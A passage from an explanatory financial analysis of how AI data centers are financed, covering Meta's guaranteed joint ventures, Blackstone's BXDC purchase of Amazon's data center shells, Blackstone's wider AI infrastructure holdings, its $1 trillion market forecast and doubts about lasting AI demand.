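- A venture's loans might fall due when new loans are expensive or unavailable.
- Private credit funds might lend freely in good times and stop in bad ones, making a downturn worse.
- A fall in property values could trigger guarantees, so that technology companies suddenly owe money.

Banks could lose money too, because they provide credit lines to the ventures and to the private credit funds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of financial regulators from the largest economies, also points out that insurers and pension funds invest in private credit funds. Losses on a data center could therefore reach people who have never invested in technology.

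In its April 2026 report on financial stability, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) analyzed how aging equipment could affect hyperscalers' balance sheets. The IMF cited projections that AI investment could exceed $3.4 trillion by 2030. It also warned that the war in the Middle East could raise borrowing costs and strain AI borrowers, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

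But the foreword to the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) lists private credit among weaknesses that are growing but may be less urgent than high government debt. In another BIS publication, *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) write that the risks to financial stability appear moderate, but that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings.

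### Why these deals may be safer than they sound

Meta discloses its obligations in its public quarterly accounts, although the word "shadow" suggests that they are secret. The accounts include its maximum loss on the Louisiana venture, the rent it has promised and the size of its guarantee. Once a lease begins, the company also has to put the promised rent on its balance sheet.

The tenants are also among the most profitable companies in the world. Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost as much as the full Louisiana guarantee. Less than two weeks of that profit would cover a year's rent on the campus, about $3.1 billion. Lending to a venture with such a tenant is far less risky than lending to a developer with an empty building.

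A long lease makes the arrangement even safer for investors, because they know what they will receive for more than a decade and the tenant cannot leave when demand weakens. A four-year lease with a guarantee offers similar protection only if the guarantee pays out when needed.

That protection is weakest in a general AI slump, because many data centers would lose value at once and Meta could owe money on both campuses while its earnings were falling. A tenant's finances can also suffer for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a privacy case, according to Rijo. The penalty is almost as large as the Louisiana guarantee, and Meta plans to appeal.

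An investor can use the public accounts to add up Meta's promises, but usually can't tell from them which insurers, banks and funds would lose money if a venture failed.

### Which concerns apply to the Blackstone deal

The ventures face refinancing risk because their $2.5 billion of mortgages might fall due before Amazon's leases end. If the buildings were still worth $5.0 billion but nervous lenders would lend only 40% of that instead of 50%, the owners would have to find $500 million, including about $376 million from BXDC. BXDC will have only about $100 million of cash after the purchase, so it would probably have to use its credit line or sell shares.

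The concern about guarantees mostly doesn't apply here, because Amazon has guaranteed the rent but has announced no guarantee of the buildings' value. If property prices fell, Amazon's own stake would lose value, but it would not face a sudden bill for the rest. BXDC's shareholders would bear most of the loss. They have less protection than Blue Owl's investors if the tenant leaves, but Amazon is committed to renting for three times as long as Meta.

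The debt will also be easier to see than in many private deals. BXDC is a listed company with a controlling stake in the ventures, so it should report all $2.5 billion of the mortgages in its own accounts. Amazon should report a lease liability of about $3.6 billion. BXDC has not named the lenders in the terms it has published.

Debt is half the buildings' value, so the lenders have a much larger cushion than in Meta's ventures or the proposed chip deal. BXDC also owns none of the chips, so it would not lose money directly if a faster one came out.

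A general fall in demand for AI computing would still hurt the trust when its leases end. If the first leases start on schedule, Meta could leave its two campuses as early as 2032 and 2033, and their owners would then also need new tenants. Those campuses already have cooling and power equipment, which a new tenant would probably have to install in BXDC's shells.

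## Blackstone's wider investment in AI infrastructure

Blackstone manages about $1.35 trillion, and BXDC is a small part of its AI investments. The Irish Times wrote in the summary line of its article on the Amazon deal that the firm "aims to become one of the largest backers" of AI infrastructure. Blackstone's executives say it already is one.

Blackstone's claims about its rank as an investor vary in strength. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's prospectus calls Blackstone the largest *financial* investor in data centers and digital infrastructure. In April, Schwarzman left out that qualifier and called the firm "the largest investor in AI-related infrastructure in the world", CoStar News (2026) reported. Blackstone (2026) made a weaker claim on its July earnings call, describing itself as "one of the largest private capital providers in the AI ecosystem".

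The April claim is hard to defend because Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, more than the value of all the data centers Blackstone has bought and built over several years. The other two claims are plausible because they exclude companies that build for their own use.

### Data center developers

Blackstone's largest AI holdings are developers, companies that find land and power, sign a tenant and put up the building. Its funds bought QTS, which operates in the United States and Europe, in 2021. In 2024 they agreed to buy AirTrunk, which builds in Australia and Asia, in a deal Blackstone valued at 24 billion Australian dollars (roughly US$16 billion). New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights* reports that Blackstone also has a 49% stake in a third developer, Rowan, which was valued at $3.8 billion excluding debt.

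Blackstone valued its data centers at $130 billion at the start of 2026 and $185 billion in July, a 42% increase. Both the July figure and an April figure of more than $150 billion include buildings under construction, and Blackstone did not say on the July call how much was finished. In April it separately counted $160 billion of possible future projects, according to MarketBeat's *Blackstone Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

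Part of the growth probably comes from new construction, since Blackstone expects to lease more than three times as much capacity in 2026 as in any earlier year. Another part comes from higher valuations. QTS added more to the value of Blackstone's investments in the second quarter than any other holding, but QTS is not publicly traded, so that gain is an estimate.

Like the $5 billion in the Amazon deal, the $185 billion is the value of the property, not the amount Blackstone's investors have put in. It probably includes debt and partners' shares. The prospectus gives a larger figure, $225 billion, for the value of the data center and digital infrastructure deals Blackstone has joined since 2018 as an owner or a lender. That total can include property it has since sold.

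Industrial Info Resources' *Blackstone Upbeat on Long-Term Outlook for U.S. Data Centers* counts nearly $150 billion of active and proposed U.S. projects by Blackstone and its subsidiaries. This outside count supports the general scale of Blackstone's claims but can't confirm the $185 billion figure, because it leaves out other countries and includes projects that may never go ahead.

Blackstone also invests in data centers through Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT), an unlisted property trust that it sells largely to individual investors. Data centers make up 27% of BREIT's portfolio, according to Commercial Observer's *Blackstone Reports Record AUM, Strong Earnings Powered by Data Centers, AI* (2026).

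### Computing ventures, company stakes and loans

In the second quarter of 2026, Blackstone also formed a company with Google that will rent out computing power on Google's own AI processors, tensor processing units (TPUs). Blackstone is initially investing up to $5 billion, and Dina reports that it holds the majority position.

Blackstone and another investment manager also set up a lending platform for customers of Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies. The platform initially provided $35 billion for one gigawatt of computing. That is $35 million per megawatt, compared with $7.7 million for the Amazon shells, presumably because most of the money goes to chips. Blackstone calls it the largest private credit investment in history, but did not say on the call how much of the $35 billion was its own.

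Blackstone owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. It also formed a business with Anthropic to help other companies adopt Anthropic's AI. That business sells services, so it is an AI investment but not an infrastructure investment.

In July, Blackstone's credit business also announced a $5.3 billion investment for Williams, an energy infrastructure company, to support projects that will power data centers.

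| Investment | Form | Reported size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS, AirTrunk and other data centers | Mostly ownership | $185 billion of property | Finished and under construction |
| Possible future data centers | Plans | $160 billion in April | Not started |
| TPU company with Google | Ownership, majority | Up to $5 billion at first | New company |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | Shares | Not given on the July call | Operating companies |
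| Broadcom platform | Loans, with another manager | $35 billion at first | Computing still to be delivered |
| Williams | Financing from the credit business | $5.3 billion | Projects in development |
| Data center and digital infrastructure companies | Loans | Over $10 billion since 2018 | Mixed |

The amounts in the table can't be meaningfully added together because property value, loans and planned construction are different things, and some of the loans may have financed property that Blackstone also owns.

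### How building, selling and holding fit together

Developers need buyers for their buildings so they can reuse their money. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a data center and leases it for $8 million a year after costs. At a cap rate of 6.5%, the building is worth about $123 million. The developer can keep the building and earn 6.5% a year on that value, or sell it for a $23 million profit and start another project.

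Investors in a development fund take more risk than the buyer of a finished, leased building, so they want a return above 6.5%. On the August call, Marone described BXDC as a buyer for owners who want to reinvest in projects that better match their "higher cost of capital".

Blackstone agreed in June 2026 to sell its stake in the three Virginia data centers, and in November to buy Amazon's buildings through BXDC. The two decisions are consistent because they involve different investors. The sellers in June were funds from Blackstone's real estate, infrastructure and Tactical Opportunities businesses, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026). Those funds had taken the development risk and could now collect the profit, whereas BXDC's shareholders bought into a company that collects rent.

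In July, Schwarzman said the gain on the unfinished Virginia buildings was several billion dollars. If it was at least $2 billion, the funds had invested at most about $1.5 billion to receive $3.5 billion from a venture that began in 2023. Waiting to sell until the buildings opened would have brought in rent but delayed that profit.

The Amazon data centers were a poor match for BXDC because they were unfinished. BXDC may buy buildings in development, but it mainly seeks ones that already earn rent. The $3.5 billion price was also well above BXDC's cash.

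Blackstone stayed invested in data centers after the June sale. It took most of the price in Digital Realty shares, and the two companies will continue to work together on other projects, Walter-Warner (2026) reported in *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes*.

Blackstone has its own reasons to want more long-term buyers. Its distributable earnings, roughly the profit available to pay its shareholders, fell 9% in the third quarter as sales of investments stalled, according to *Blackstone Q3 earnings* (Almazora, 2026). Blackstone has $185 billion of data centers and will eventually have a great deal to sell, but BXDC can't buy much of it at its present size.

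### The $1 trillion estimate

Blackstone expects the market for stabilized data centers in the United States to reach $1 trillion by 2030. According to New Project Media, the prospectus puts the market's value at $175 billion in 2023 and $275 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 25% a year. To reach $1 trillion, the market would have to grow almost 30% a year for five more years. At the earlier rate, it would reach about $850 billion in 2030.

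The construction needed to expand the country's data centers from $275 billion to $1 trillion in value looks achievable. At the trust's assumed price of $15 million per megawatt, $275 billion would buy about 18 gigawatts of data centers and $1 trillion about 67, so the country would need to add about 48 gigawatts. Tenants leased 13 gigawatts in 2025, and the trust expected them to lease 20 or more in 2026. If developers finished those buildings on time, they would supply over two-thirds of the increase.

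The forecast is more sensitive to price. At the $7.7 million per megawatt BXDC is paying for Amazon's mostly unequipped shells, 67 gigawatts would be worth only about $515 billion.

Blackstone's own statements have also become less specific. The April forecast had a five-year deadline. In July, Schwarzman said the market could grow to $1 trillion "over time", and in August Pell said "over the next several years". Pell also expected the sector to double in size. The market's value would have to multiply by 3.6 to reach $1 trillion, so if capacity only doubled, each megawatt would have to be worth about 80% more. Pell may have meant that the sector would double in a shorter period, but he did not give one.

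Even if the estimate is right, it includes buildings whose owners don't want to sell. The value of completed and planned deals gives a better idea of what a buyer might find. S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026) puts American data center deals at $63.35 billion in 2025. The planned takeover of one developer, Aligned Data Centers, accounted for $40 billion of that, leaving about $23 billion for all other deals.

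That remainder equals about 8.5% of Blackstone's $275 billion estimate for the same year. At that ratio, a $1 trillion market would produce around $85 billion of deals a year. The comparison is rough because S&P Global's total covers more than stabilized buildings. But $85 billion would be 17 times the size of the Amazon deal, so the trust could grow for years even if the market fell well short of $1 trillion.

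### Buying from hyperscalers

BXDC claims that buying from hyperscalers doubles its market, according to secwatch.observer's summary. This would be true if hyperscalers owned about as much suitable property as developers and other investors do.

The hyperscalers probably own enough buildings for the claim to be reasonable. Pell expected the five largest to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and $3 trillion over five years. At New Carlisle, shells would account for about a fifth of the cost of a full AI data center. At that share, $600 billion of the $3 trillion would go to shells, on top of the buildings hyperscalers already own. The true figure would be lower, because some of the spending is abroad and some pays for chips in rented buildings.

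It is harder to say whether hyperscalers will sell. Developers sell finished buildings because their investors want higher returns than those buildings earn. That doesn't apply to Amazon, which can raise money more cheaply by selling bonds, so it needs another reason to sell, such as protection against a fall in the buildings' value.

Gray, Blackstone's president, predicted in July that hyperscalers would sell some of their data centers as they needed more capital. Amazon signed less than four months later, which supports his prediction, but one $5 billion deal doesn't show that Microsoft, Google or Meta will also sell. Pell told investors in August that the cost of the building boom could create opportunities to work with "the hyperscalers themselves". He presented this as an addition to buying from developers, but the first seller was a hyperscaler.

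Pell thought unsettled debt markets could bring more sellers. If bond investors demand higher interest from hyperscalers, a sale-leaseback becomes a better alternative. But mortgage rates might rise at the same time, and BXDC would then have to pay less for each building to earn the same return.

The trust's fee schedule suggests that it is meant to grow much larger. The manager's 1% fee starts to fall only when BXDC's market value passes $25 billion, according to New Project Media, and the lowest rate applies only above $75 billion. At $17.22 a share, the trust's market value would have to grow more than 14-fold before the fee began to fall.

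BXDC also hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating, which would let it borrow without pledging particular buildings. For now it depends heavily on its share price. Pell argued in August that listed data center REITs had a favorable market because investors valued their buildings more highly than private sellers did. BXDC lacks that advantage at $17.22 a share, which values the Amazon buildings at less than it is paying for them.

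### Doubts about AI demand

Schwarzman acknowledged in July that there was a risk of "excessive exuberance" about AI. He said Blackstone had chosen its investments carefully and that many had meaningful protection against losses. For data centers, that protection is mainly a long lease to a tenant with good credit.

Analysts have pressed the firm on whether demand will last. In August, Lynch asked BXDC's managers how supply and demand would change if Meta leased computing capacity to Anthropic. They replied that "the world has run out of compute" and that hyperscalers would find many ways to earn money from what they build.

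That answer is only partly reassuring. If Anthropic wants Meta's capacity, demand for computing is strong overall. But a hyperscaler with spare capacity may also need fewer rented buildings, and a landlord's income depends on its own tenants. Gray argued more cautiously that shortages of energy and chips, along with local opposition, made finished data centers more valuable, "at least in the near term". The Amazon leases, however, run until about 2038.

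A long lease protects only some of Blackstone's holdings. If demand for AI fell sharply, shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would have no such protection, and the new TPU company would have to find customers in a weaker market. Developers could also end up with land and power commitments but no tenants.

These losses could happen at the same time. AI-related holdings accounted for nine of Blackstone's ten largest increases in value in the second quarter. That concentration would hurt its investors in a slump, and data centers would be hardest to sell for cash when other owners were also trying to sell.
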